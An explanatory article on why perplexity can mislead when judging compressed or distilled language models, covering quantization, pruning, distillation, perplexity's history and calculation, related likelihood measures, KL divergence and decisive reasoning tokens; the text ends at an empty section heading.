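# Why Perplexity Can Mislead When Judging Compressed or Distilled Language Models

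## Model compression and why perplexity is used to judge it

Perplexity expresses how well a language model predicts a given text, and lower is better. Engineers use it mostly to compare models. They routinely make a smaller or cheaper version of a large model and report that the perplexity has hardly changed. Readers tend to take this as evidence that the new version can do what the original can. The strength of that evidence depends on what perplexity measures, how the engineers shrank the model, and what its users need from it.

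A language model assigns a probability to each token, or piece of text, that could come next in a text. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare one is split into several. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the opening "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the opening and runs the model again on the longer text. A chatbot repeats these steps to write an answer.

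The model calculates the probabilities using its weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterward. Large models have billions of weights. In the usual design, called the transformer, the weights are arranged in a stack of layers, and every token passes through each layer. Part of each layer, called attention, lets the model use information from earlier tokens.

### How a model gets smaller

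A language model's weights must all fit in memory before it can produce a token. Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Compressing LLMs* that a GPT model with 175 billion weights takes up 325 GB, so loading it requires at least five 80 GB graphics processors. Larger models also use more energy and cost more to run. Developers compress models to reduce these demands, mostly in one of three ways.

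Quantization stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. A weight usually occupies 16 bits. With 4 bits it can take only sixteen values, so a typical method divides the weights into small groups, gives each group its own scale, and rounds every weight to the nearest of sixteen points on that scale. This shrinks a model with 8 billion weights from 16 GB to a little over 4 GB. It removes no weights but slightly changes nearly all of them. GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used methods, round only the weights. They first run sample text, called calibration text, through the model to find where rounding would disturb its output most. SmoothQuant uses 8 bits and also rounds the intermediate values the model computes as it runs.

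Pruning removes parts of the model. The finest-grained methods set individual weights to zero. The simplest rule removes the weights closest to zero, while SparseGPT and Wanda, the usual choices in research, also use calibration text to estimate which weights the model can do without. The resulting zeros are scattered, and ordinary hardware takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. Fixed patterns are a compromise. In the 2:4 pattern, at most two of every four neighbouring weights can be nonzero, and some chips can use this regularity to skip work. Coarser methods remove whole neurons, layers, or experts (parallel sub-networks in some models, only a few of which handle any one token). This leaves an ordinary network with fewer parts, which runs faster on any machine, but it gives the method less choice about what to remove, since deleting a layer also deletes any useful weights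 in it.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the basic version, both models read the same text, and training brings the student's next-token probabilities close to the teacher's. The student can learn more this way than from the text alone, because the teacher gives a probability for every plausible next token, while the text shows only the one its writer used. Some methods also train the student to copy the teacher's internal values, and many train it on text the teacher generated. A student that starts from random weights needs a great deal of training, so engineers often prune a model first, then distill with the pruned model as the student and the original as the teacher. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a comparison of compression methods, describes this as the current practice where training a student from scratch would cost too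 much.

A student can also have a different design from its teacher. Attention needs a lot of memory and computation on long texts because the model must keep a record of every earlier token. A hybrid student keeps attention in a few layers and replaces the rest with layers that use a fixed-size memory, which they update with each token. Its memory and computation needs grow much more slowly as the text gets longer. But a fixed-size memory can't hold all of an arbitrarily long text, so the student loses some details that its teacher could have looked up.

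These methods damage a model in different ways. Rounding adds a small error nearly everywhere, pruning removes particular parts, and distillation produces a model that may compute similar probabilities in a different way. A single score used to judge all of them would have to reflect each kind of damage.

### Can the small model replace the large one?

Suppose a company uses a large model to answer customers' questions about their contracts, and an engineer makes a smaller version that fits on one graphics processor instead of four. The smaller model may be good overall, but before switching, the company needs to know whether it still does the particular things customers rely on.

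Jaiswal and colleagues call a compressed model "matching" on a task if its performance falls no more than 5% short of the original's. Many earlier studies used a stricter standard, either equal performance or a margin of 1%. The margin is debatable, but the definition rightly compares the compressed model with its own original on each task separately, so a model can match on summarizing documents and fail on answering questions from memory.

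A complete answer therefore takes a lot of work. The engineer would have to list the tasks, find or write test questions for each, and have both models answer all of them. Someone would then have to mark the answers, and people can disagree about how to mark free text. A single number that could replace this process would save days of work.

### The appeal of perplexity

Perplexity is such a number, and the case for it is better than its critics sometimes allow.

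Measuring perplexity requires no labelled answers, because the test material is ordinary text and the right answer at each position is the next token. Nobody has to write questions or check replies, and any language or subject with enough written text can be used.

Perplexity is also fast to compute. In one pass over an existing text, the model produces a probability for every token in a long passage. Writing an answer is slower because the model must produce each token before it can start the next. Measuring perplexity on a standard test text takes minutes on a single graphics processor, so someone developing a compression method can try dozens of settings in a day.

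Perplexity also changes more smoothly than a test score. On a test of 200 questions, the score can move only in steps of half a percentage point, and a slightly worse rounding method may not change any answers. That same method slightly shifts the probabilities of thousands of tokens, and perplexity reflects the combined effect of those shifts. This sensitivity helps engineers tune a method, because they can see which of two nearly identical settings is better. However, a small, reliable difference in perplexity may not matter to the person who uses the model.

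Perplexity also matches the training objective. In the first and longest stage of training, a language model predicts the next token in a very large body of text, and developers adjust its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale (the next section gives the formula), so measuring it after compression checks whether the model still does what that stage taught it.

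Predicting tokens can take both skill and knowledge. Jurafsky and Martin give the examples of completing "The square root of 4 is", which takes some arithmetic, and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", which takes a fact about Virginia Woolf. A model that predicts all kinds of text well has had to learn a good deal of both, so it seems reasonable to expect that a compressed model that still predicts well has kept what it learned. Most of the trust in perplexity rests on this inference. The inference has a gap, though, because few of the tokens in a text are so demanding. Jurafsky and Martin treat perplexity as one sort of accuracy, "accuracy at predicting words", and measure question answering, translation and reasoning separately.

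Perplexity seems especially well suited to judging compression because a compressed model normally keeps its original's tokenizer. Perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently, but here both models can read the same tokens in the same order, so any difference in perplexity is due to the models. Jaiswal and colleagues see the similarity between the two models as a difficulty. Unrelated models differ in size, training and design, and usually differ widely in what they can do. A compressed model is a near copy of its original, so a good measure has to be sensitive to subtle differences. In their view, perplexity fails to pick up these differences. Later sections cover experiments in which a compressed model kept a good perplexity but lost the ability to reason.

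Perplexity is customarily measured on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles that the encyclopedia's editors had rated as good or featured. Perplexity depends on the text as well as the model, so a new method's result means little unless earlier methods were tested on the same text. Once the first influential papers on compression had reported WikiText perplexity, later ones had to report it as well. Von Rad and colleagues find that much of the literature still relies on it, together with multiple-choice tests of factual knowledge and single-step reasoning. Many claims about compressed models therefore rest on how well those models predict carefully edited English encyclopedia prose.

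### Origins in speech recognition

Perplexity dates from the 1970s, when Frederick Jelinek and his colleagues at IBM were building machines to transcribe speech. These machines combined an acoustic model, which scored how well a sound fitted a word, with a language model, which estimated how likely the word was given the words before it. The IBM group introduced the term "language model" for the second part.

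Jelinek and colleagues wanted to measure how hard a speech recognition task was. In 1977, they used counterexamples to show that vocabulary size, the obvious measure, is inadequate. Difficulty depends on how many words are plausible at each point, which perplexity expresses as an equivalent number of equally likely choices. One task they tabulated had a vocabulary of 1,011 words but a perplexity of only 6.4 per word, because its grammar ruled out most words at most points. Another had just 250 words but a perplexity of 7.7, making it slightly harder by this measure. A third allowed any of 1,000 words to follow any other, but its perplexity was only about 21 because some words were much more likely than the rest. In the same paper, they acknowledged that perplexity had "certain weaknesses".

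In that paper, perplexity described a task. It became a measure of models when researchers kept the text fixed and compared how much probability different language models assigned to it. Researchers wanted to reduce the word error rate, which is the number of words the recognizer got wrong as a share of the words spoken, but measuring it meant running the whole recognizer with each model. Perplexity gave them a more convenient way to compare models.

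By the late 1990s, researchers were reporting that lower perplexity did not always mean fewer speech recognition errors. Ito, Kohda and Ostendorf (1999), in *A New Metric for Stochastic Language Model Evaluation*, noted that perplexity tracked the error rate well for simple models, which predict each word from the few before it, but that others had found a poor match for more complicated models. Clarkson and Robinson (1999), in *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures*, wrote that in many cases a new language model had a much lower perplexity than the old one, but the recognizer made at least as many mistakes.

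To isolate the problem, Clarkson and Robinson compared two language models with the same perplexity. The baseline was a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. The other was a mixture of smaller models, each specialized in a topic or style. Such mixtures tended to have lower perplexity, so the researchers cut the mixture's training data to 42% of the full amount, which raised its perplexity to match the baseline's at 134.4. The speech recognizer got 37.9% of words wrong with the baseline and 39.3% with the mixture.

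Clarkson and Robinson then compared how often each model gave the words of the test text a high, middling or low probability. The two curves almost coincided, so the models gave the correct words similar probabilities across the whole range, not only on average. The difference between the models therefore had to lie in the probabilities they gave to all the other words, which compete with the correct one when the recognizer makes its choice. Perplexity does not include those probabilities. When Clarkson and Robinson added a term for how widely a model spread its probability over the whole vocabulary, the new measure tracked the error rate slightly better than perplexity did.

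The same paper also contains the best argument for perplexity. Across fifty language models, perplexity had a correlation of 0.955 with word error rate, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. The models ranged from ones that used a single previous word to elaborate mixtures, and their training text differed in amount and source. Perplexity separated poor models from good ones very well across this wide range, but it could still be misleading for two models that were close together. A mildly compressed model is usually close to its original, so choosing between them is more like choosing between the matched pair than choosing among the fifty.

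## Computing perplexity and related likelihood scores

The chain rule of probability combines a language model's next-token probabilities into a probability for a whole text. It multiplies the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on to the end. For a text of *n* tokens,

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

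This product shrinks as the text gets longer, so on its own it would make every long text look badly predicted. Perplexity corrects for length. *The Word and the Way* (2026), a study of German medical language models, defines it as the inverse of the text's probability, normalized by the number of tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=P(x_1,\dots,x_n)^{-1/n}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

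The two forms are equal, but programs use the second because the product of several hundred thousand probabilities is too small for a computer to store, while the sum of their logarithms is not.

If a model gives the four tokens of a text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, their product is 0.01. The perplexity is the fourth root of the inverse of that product, 100, which is about 3.16. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among about three equally likely tokens at each step. Logarithms give the same result. The negative log-probabilities are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, their mean is 1.15, and *e* to the power 1.15 is about 3.16. The last token accounts for half of the sum. A second model that gave the last token 0.2 but the first only 0.25, with the other two unchanged, would have the same perplexity.

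### Tokenizers and bits per byte

Suppose a second model, with a different tokenizer, splits the same text into five tokens and also assigns the whole text a probability of 0.01. Its perplexity is the fifth root of 100, or about 2.51. It looks clearly better than the first model, even though both assign the text the same probability. *Objective vs. Search* (2026), a study of tokenizers, describes this as a bias against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences.

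The usual remedy is to divide by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Bits per byte takes the logarithm to base 2 and divides by the number of bytes the text occupies in storage:

$$\mathrm{BPB}=\frac{-\log_2 P(\text{text})}{\text{bytes}}=\frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}}\times\log_2 \mathrm{PPL}.$$

If the text in the example is 20 bytes long, both models score 0.33 bits per byte. Some programs divide by the number of words instead and report word-level perplexity. If the example text has two words, its word-level perplexity is 10, so a reader needs to know the unit before comparing two figures.

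*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) disputes the common description of bits per byte as independent of the tokenizer. The tokenizer determines the number of tokens per byte and affects how many bits the model needs for each token, so even untrained models with different tokenizers get different scores. For example, an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 256 single bytes needs 8 bits per byte. One with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens that average four bytes each needs 16 bits per token, or 4 bits per byte. The objection is correct, but bits per byte is still a fair way to compare complete systems, each a model with its tokenizer. It doesn't show how much of the difference between two systems comes from the model and how much from the tokenizer.

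A pruned or quantized model normally keeps the original model's tokenizer, so perplexity and bits per byte will rank the two models the same way. The choice between them matters when a distilled student comes from a different model family than its teacher, because the two may use different tokenizers.

### Settings that change the score

Even with one model and one tokenizer, there is no single correct perplexity, because the score depends first on the text. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, scored 5.13 on WikiText, 7.65 on the web pages of C4 and 8.11 on the old books of PG-19. Which of two models looks better can also depend on the text. In the same study, Google's Gemma-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which share a tokenizer, almost tied on WikiText, at 6.40 and 6.38. Gemma-7B did better on web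 pages (10.71 against 11.33) and worse on books (11.39 against 10.55).

WikiText scores can even rank models in the wrong order. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports on models trained on web pages selected for educational content. A model trained on five times the commonly recommended amount of text beat one trained on the recommended amount in all six other tests, but scored worse on WikiText, at 2.30 bits per byte against 1.91. The paper leaves WikiText out of its main results. A broader test text gives some protection. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses 18,523 documents that include books, web pages, code and Reddit posts as well as Wikipedia. A compression method can also gain an advantage if its calibration text resembles the test text.

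The next setting is segment length. A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, so the program has to cut a long test text into segments. The first tokens of each segment are hard to predict because the model has almost no context for them, and shorter segments contain a larger share of these tokens.

Papers use different block lengths. *Spectral-MoE* (2026) cuts WikiText-2 into blocks of 2,048 tokens. Llama 2's tokenizer splits the text into 341,469 tokens, enough to fill 166 blocks, and the program discards the 1,501 left over. *Not All Dimensions Are Equal* (2026) cuts the same test articles into blocks of 4,096. llama.cpp, a popular program for running quantized models, has used a default of 512, according to the notes in its *llama : require first token to be BOS*.

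These differences can be larger than the effect an engineer is trying to measure. Unquantized Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of about 5.79 in llama.cpp's *Perplexity* documentation, while Owen and colleagues got 5.13 with segments of 4,096 tokens. The 0.66 gap is eight times the increase in llama.cpp's table for a common 4-bit version of the model.

Segments can also overlap. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* measures the effect on GPT-2 Large, which reads at most 1,024 tokens. With separate segments, the model's perplexity on WikiText-2 is 19.44. If each segment instead starts 512 tokens after the previous one, and the program scores only the new tokens in each, nearly every scored token has at least 512 tokens of context, and the perplexity falls to 16.44. Hugging Face recommends overlap because the result is closer to the full chain rule, which conditions each token on all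 the tokens before it.

The objection to overlap is that it takes more computation. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that moving a window of length *L* by *s* tokens at a time can take up to *L/s* times as much computation as scoring separate segments. They chose separate segments for lm-evaluation-harness, the widely used testing program they develop. Separate segments distort the score less for models that read long segments, since fewer tokens then fall near the start of one. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025), a study of code completion, describes scoring only the second half of each segment, which guarantees context with less computation than overlap but leaves half of the text unscored.

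Programs also differ in what they put into a segment. Many join all the articles into one long text, so the end of one article serves as context for the start of the next. lm-evaluation-harness scores each document separately, according to its *LM Base Class* documentation.

Perplexity can also depend on whether a special start token comes before the text. With one, the program can score the text from its first token, as *Evaluation of Language Models in the Medical Context Under Resource-Constrained Settings* (2024) describes. Without one, it has to begin at the second. For some models, the effect is much larger than one extra token would suggest. Owen and colleagues found that leaving out the start token worsened perplexity in every Gemma model they tested. In *Gemma-2-9B-it scores*, a user, saishf, asked why that model ranked so low on a public leaderboard, and the maintainers replied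 that a missing start token was the most likely cause. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* found little difference between models trained with a start token and models trained without one. Together, these results suggest that either convention works as long as testing follows the one used in training.

### Input length

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Perplexity*, studied the amount of context in more detail. They gave Llama and Qwen models text from C4 in inputs of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens and averaged over each whole input. Perplexity fell steadily as the inputs got longer:

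| Model | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.81 | 12.94 | 12.08 | 11.24 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.07 | 12.23 | 11.22 | 10.31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.17 | 9.55 | 8.83 | 8.16 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10.06 | 9.44 | 8.71 | 8.05 |

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored almost as well on 8,192-token inputs as the 32-billion-parameter model did on 1,024-token inputs. When Cheng and colleagues split the long inputs into windows of 1,024 tokens, each model's perplexity was the same at every input length. Window size had a larger effect when windows were very short, and widening them from 16 tokens to 1,024 lowered perplexity by 57% to 62%.

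Quantized versions of Llama-3.2-1B were also tested. With the 4-bit AWQ method, perplexity fell from 15.2 at about 1,000 tokens to 12.6 at about 8,000. At equal lengths, the quantized version's perplexity is about 10% higher than the original's for the short inputs and 12% higher for the long ones. But comparing the quantized version's 12.6 with the original's 13.81 at 1,024 tokens would make it look as if quantization had improved the model.

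Oddly, Llama-3.2-3B has a higher perplexity than the 1B model at every length in the study, whereas Owen and colleagues found the 3B model clearly better on C4, as its size would suggest. The absolute figures therefore warrant some caution, but perplexity falls with length in all five models. Cheng and colleagues call this fall a bias in perplexity. That seems a little harsh, because text is easier to predict when the model has read more of it, and the error lies in comparing scores taken at different lengths.

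### A fair comparison with the original

The last setting is the version of the model. Developers usually release a base model, trained only to predict text, and a chat version trained further on conversations. According to llama.cpp's documentation, this further training typically raises perplexity even though people rate the model's answers more highly. Comparing a compressed chat model with an uncompressed base model would therefore mix the effects of compression and chat training.

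To measure the effect of compression alone, an engineer should run the original and compressed models in the same program, on the same text prepared in the same way. The tokenizer, segment length, overlap, start token and set of scored tokens should all match, and the original should be the exact version that the engineer compressed. Copying the original's score from its published paper usually breaks several of these conditions. Biderman and colleagues advise against copying results from other implementations unless the engineer can verify that the same code produced them.

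Matching settings make a comparison fair, but they may not suit the model's intended use. If every segment has 2,048 tokens, the scores can't be used to detect whether a model has lost the ability to use text from 20,000 tokens earlier. That may be the main risk for a hybrid student, because its fixed-size memory is most likely to fail on long texts.

### Four measures that share a name

Researchers use "perplexity" or "perplexity-based" for several measures besides the perplexity of running text. All of them use next-token probabilities, but they differ in which tokens they include and what they measure.

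Perplexity on ordinary prose averages over every token. It detects broad damage very well, since a model that predicts most words worse will have a visibly higher score, but it can't locate the damage. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) examines this problem with pairs of nearly identical prompts, one correct and one incorrect. A lower total score for the correct prompt doesn't show that the model reacted to the words that make it correct, so the study scores each token separately and checks whether those words account for the difference.

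The second measure scores only the tokens of an answer. LAMBADA, a common test of this kind, gives the model a passage and asks for its final word, which depends on the wider context. In an example that iwiwi (2023) reproduces, two people talk about an unplanned pregnancy and the missing word is "miscarriage". The program adds up the log-probabilities of the answer *y* given the passage *x*:

$$\ln P(y\mid x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ln P(y_j\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}).$$

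The code in lm-evaluation-harness' *Metrics* documentation averages the log-likelihood per answer, whatever the number of tokens in each, and takes the exponential of the negative average. A two-token answer with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 therefore counts as 10 (one divided by 0.1), while ordinary perplexity, which averages per token, would give 3.16. The two scores aren't comparable, even though both are called perplexity.

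Answer perplexity leaves out the easy words of the passage, so it can detect a loss that averaging over running text would dilute. But it depends on one exact wording, so if a compressed model moves some probability from the listed answer to an equally good synonym, its score gets worse even though its answers don't. Programs often also report accuracy on the same items, counting an answer as correct if the model would produce it by picking the most probable token at each step.

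### Likelihood ranking

The third measure, likelihood ranking, turns probabilities into a multiple-choice score. For each question, the program calculates ln *P*(*y* | *x*) for every listed answer and takes the one with the highest value as the model's choice, without having the model write anything. Most of the familiar benchmark scores for compressed models come from this method.

Ranking answers by raw likelihood favours short ones, because each additional token multiplies the total by another probability below 1. Suppose the correct answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, and a wrong answer has a single token with probability 0.2. The correct answer's total is 0.1, so the wrong answer ranks higher. Dividing each answer's total log-probability by its number of tokens gives –0.77 for the correct answer and –1.61 for the wrong one, which puts the correct answer first.

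EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* compares this correction with two others. Dividing by the answer's length in bytes has a similar effect but doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The other method subtracts the log-probability the model gives the answer without the question, which measures how much the question raises the answer's probability. No method is standard. *Not All Dimensions Are Equal* divides by tokens on two of its tests and by characters on a third. The same label can also refer to different methods. Biderman and colleagues describe the "acc_norm" score of lm-evaluation-harness as dividing by bytes, but the program's current code divides by characters. The two counts are nearly always equal for plain English, but in many other scripts a character takes several bytes.

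The layout of the question can matter more than any of this. Biderman and colleagues tested models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, in two layouts. In one, the model read only the question, and the program ranked the answers by their full text. In the other, the model also read the answers, labelled A to D, and the program ranked the letters. Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% with the first layout and 81.3% with the second. GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 38.0% to 26.6%, barely above guessing. Comparing a compressed model's score with the original's is therefore of little use if the two were tested with different layouts.

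Likelihood ranking can detect when a model no longer ranks the correct answer above the listed wrong ones, but it doesn't account for answers outside the list. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.001 and each wrong one 0.0005, it gets the question right, even though it would almost certainly have written something else if it had generated its own answer. The score also doesn't measure the margin between answers, so a compressed model can lose most of its margin on every question and still get the same score.

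### KL divergence from the original

The fourth measure needs no correct answers, because it compares the compressed model directly with its original. Both models read the same text. At each position *i*, the original gives a distribution *P* over all the tokens in the vocabulary *V*, and the compressed model gives a distribution *Q*. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between them is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_i\,\|\,Q_i)=\sum_{v\in V}P_i(v)\,\ln\frac{P_i(v)}{Q_i(v)},$$

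and the reported score is usually its mean over all positions. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose only three tokens are possible. The original gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the compressed model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is the one in the text, this position adds the same amount to both models' perplexity. The KL divergence is 0.3 ln 3 + 0.2 ln 0.5, or 0.19, because the models give the other two tokens different probabilities. Clarkson and Robinson's matched speech models also differed in the probabilities of words that weren't in the test text.

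A second advantage of KL divergence is that changes at different positions can't cancel, because it is never negative. In perplexity, changes can cancel when a compressed model gives the correct token a higher probability than the original model did at some positions and a lower one at others. If the text was sampled from the original model's own probabilities, the expected rise in average negative log-probability equals the mean KL divergence. This equality isn't guaranteed for text written by people, so perplexity may hardly change even as the two models' distributions diverge.

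To measure KL divergence with llama.cpp, an engineer first runs the original model and saves its output for the whole vocabulary at every position. On the WikiText-2 test set, the saved output takes up 11 GiB for Llama 2 and 37 GiB for Llama 3, which has a larger vocabulary. The program then runs the quantized model on the same text and compares the two models' outputs. This requires a shared vocabulary, so it can't compare a student with a teacher that uses a different tokenizer.

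A large KL divergence is evidence that a model has changed, but the change may be harmless or even an improvement. For example, further training on conversations would produce a large divergence even though people prefer the resulting model. KL divergence also doesn't show which tasks have suffered, and because it is averaged over ordinary text, it gives little weight to rare positions where the models disagree completely.

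### Generation-based scoring

All four measures score the model on supplied text. The model predicts each token from the true preceding tokens, even when it would have generated different ones.

This means that the model's mistakes don't carry over to later predictions. Suppose a worked solution reads "17 × 6 = 102, and 102 + 5 = 107". A damaged model may put most of its probability on 112 for the first result. The program records a low probability for 102, but the model still reads the correct 102 before predicting 107, so it only has to add 5. If the same model had written the solution, it would have continued from 112 and arrived at 117.

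In generation-based scoring, the program supplies only the question. The model writes its answer token by token, reading its own earlier tokens, until it reaches a stopping point, and the program then marks the answer. *When Perplexity Lies* (Kostelec, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with likelihood ranking, which it calls "perplexity-based" evaluation, and points out that a model can rank correct answers highly without being able to generate them.

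Biderman and colleagues see uses for both generated answers and likelihood scores. Evaluating generated answers is closer to how people use chatbots, and is often the only option for commercial models whose providers don't release token probabilities. Likelihood scores can still distinguish between weak models, or between base models that don't follow instructions, when their written answers would be too poor to grade.

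Generation settings must also match between the compressed model and its original. The program can pick the most probable token every time or draw tokens at random, which can change the answer from run to run. It also needs a rule for finding the final answer in the output, often a pattern such as a number after the words "the answer is". If a compressed model calculates correctly but no longer phrases its conclusion that way, the program marks it wrong. Biderman and colleagues recommend reading a small batch of outputs before running the full test, which is the simplest way to tell a wrong answer from a correct one in the wrong format.

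## Why an average over tokens can hide a lost ability

Perplexity gives every token the same weight. In a problem that takes several steps, a few tokens may determine whether the final answer is right, and the model has to produce them itself, one after another. A compressed model can therefore have almost the same perplexity as the original model but lose most of its ability to solve such problems.

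### Ten tokens in a thousand

Take a text of 1,000 tokens on which the original model has a perplexity of 6.00. Ten of the tokens are decisive, perhaps because they hold the intermediate results of a calculation, and the original gives each of them a probability of 0.9. In the compressed model those ten probabilities are 0.3, and the other 990 are unchanged. The negative log-probability of each decisive token rises by ln(0.9/0.3), or 1.10. The sum over the text rises by 10.99 and the average by 0.011, so the new perplexity is

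$$6.00\times e^{0.011}\approx 6.07.$$

That increase is slightly smaller than the one llama.cpp's documentation lists for a common 4-bit version of Llama-2-7B, which most engineers would accept without further checks. But suppose one wrong decisive token ruins the answer, and the program samples tokens from the model's distribution. The chance of getting all ten decisive tokens right then falls from 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, to 0.3¹⁰, or 0.0006%.

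In general, when the probabilities of a share *f* of the tokens fall by a factor *r*, perplexity is multiplied by *r* to the power *f*. When *f* is 1%, even a large drop in those probabilities raises perplexity only slightly. If the ten probabilities fell to 0.01, perplexity would be only 6.28.

Small gains on the other 990 tokens can hide even the rise to 6.07. To cancel it, the model would have to give each of those tokens about 1.1% more probability, for example 0.506 instead of 0.500. Calibrating on text that resembles the test text could plausibly produce gains of that size.

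The collapse is less certain if the program always picks the most probable token. If the correct token at a decisive step has probability 0.3, the program always picks it when no other token is more probable and never picks it when one is. Perplexity is the same in both cases because it uses only the correct token's probability.

### How few tokens decide an answer

The example assumes that one token in a hundred is decisive. Several groups have tried to find such tokens in the reasoning that models write before answering.

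*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. The researchers collected over a million tokens from Qwen3-8B's answers to competition mathematics problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, meaning that the model was practically certain, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672. The uncertain tokens were often words such as "however", "suppose" and "since", where the argument could change direction, while the near-certain ones were often word endings and pieces of formulas. The researchers then trained models with rewards for correct final answers, but updated them only on the most uncertain 20% of tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as when trained on all tokens, and a 32-billion-parameter model scored 11 points higher on the AIME 2025 competition problems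 than when trained on all tokens. Training on only the other 80% made performance much worse.

High entropy is only a loose marker of the tokens that matter to the reasoning, though. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens help to plan a solution, while many of the rest only vary the phrasing. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model whose probability is split between "company" and "company's", where the choice doesn't affect the reasoning. A better test is to change the token, let the model continue, and check whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) calls a token critical if the model reaches the right answer with it and a wrong one with every reasonable alternative.

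Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough version of this test in *Cliff Tokens*. At each token of a solution, they had the model write 64 continuations and counted how many reached the right answer. A "cliff" is a token at which this success rate drops by more than 0.1 plus a margin for sampling noise. In one solution, Llama-3.1-8B had to factorize 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13. It wrote a 7 where the 3 belonged, and most continuations after that digit failed.

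Ko and colleagues then restarted wrong solutions just before and just after their first cliff. On GSM1K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B solved 60% when restarted before the cliff and 23% when restarted after it, a difference due to a single token. Still, 32.4% of all solutions with a cliff ended correctly.

These studies compare tokens within one model. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) compared two models, which is closer to judging a compressed model against its original. They had Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small model without reasoning training, write solutions, and measured how much its distribution at each token differed from that of Qwen3-8B, a larger reasoning model. The two models disagreed markedly at about 8% of the tokens, and the strongest disagreements clustered near the start, where the model chooses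 an approach. When the larger model supplied the next token at those positions and the small model wrote everything else, the small model recovered most of the larger one's reasoning performance.

These studies define decisive tokens differently, so the shares they report aren't comparable. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics, and the studies don't establish that compression damages decisive tokens more than others. But they make the example realistic. If compression did damage those tokens, an average over the whole text would barely change.

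### Predicting after a correct prefix

A perplexity test gives the model the correct preceding text even after it makes a mistake. Training does the same, in a procedure called teacher forcing. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) explains that, as a result, the model never learns to recover from its mistakes. This mismatch between continuing from correct text and continuing from its own output is called exposure bias.

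*DistillLens* (2026), a study of distillation, uses a measure that separates the two. Let ε(*l*) be the student's average divergence from the teacher per token, over *l* tokens, when the student reads text the teacher wrote. Let *R*(*l*) be the total divergence when the student reads its own text. Without exposure bias, *R*(*l*) would equal *l* × ε(*l*), so the excess is

$$\frac{R(l)-l\,\varepsilon(l)}{l\,\varepsilon(l)}\times 100\%.$$

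If a student diverges from its teacher by 0.02 per token on the teacher's text, we would expect a total divergence of 2 over 100 tokens. If the total is 3 when the student writes its own text, it is 50% higher than expected. Perplexity on supplied text doesn't measure that extra divergence. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) reports that, in a distilled student, the gap between these two kinds of error widens as the output gets longer.

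*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how a model's earlier mistakes affect its later accuracy. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model looked up the number for a given word and added it to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added properly to the total it had, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake did not by itself make later turns count as wrong.

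Accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a flawless history, but they too got worse when the history contained mistakes. Measuring perplexity in effect tests a model only on flawless histories, so it would miss this weakness. Qwen3 models that write out their thinking before each answer didn't have this problem, possibly because their thinking didn't refer to earlier answers.

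A correct prefix can also reveal the hard part of a task. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) discusses models that must find a path through a graph. Once the first step is given, a model can complete the path with a simple shortcut, so training on finished paths may never teach it to choose that step. Suppose a path has ten steps, and the model guesses blindly among five branches at the first step but predicts the other nine with certainty. Its perplexity on correct paths is the tenth root of 5, or about 1.17, which looks excellent, yet it succeeds only one time in five when it has to find the path itself. The paper distinguishes this failure from accumulating errors, because backtracking may repair accumulated errors but can't help a model that never learned to plan.

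### Errors over many steps

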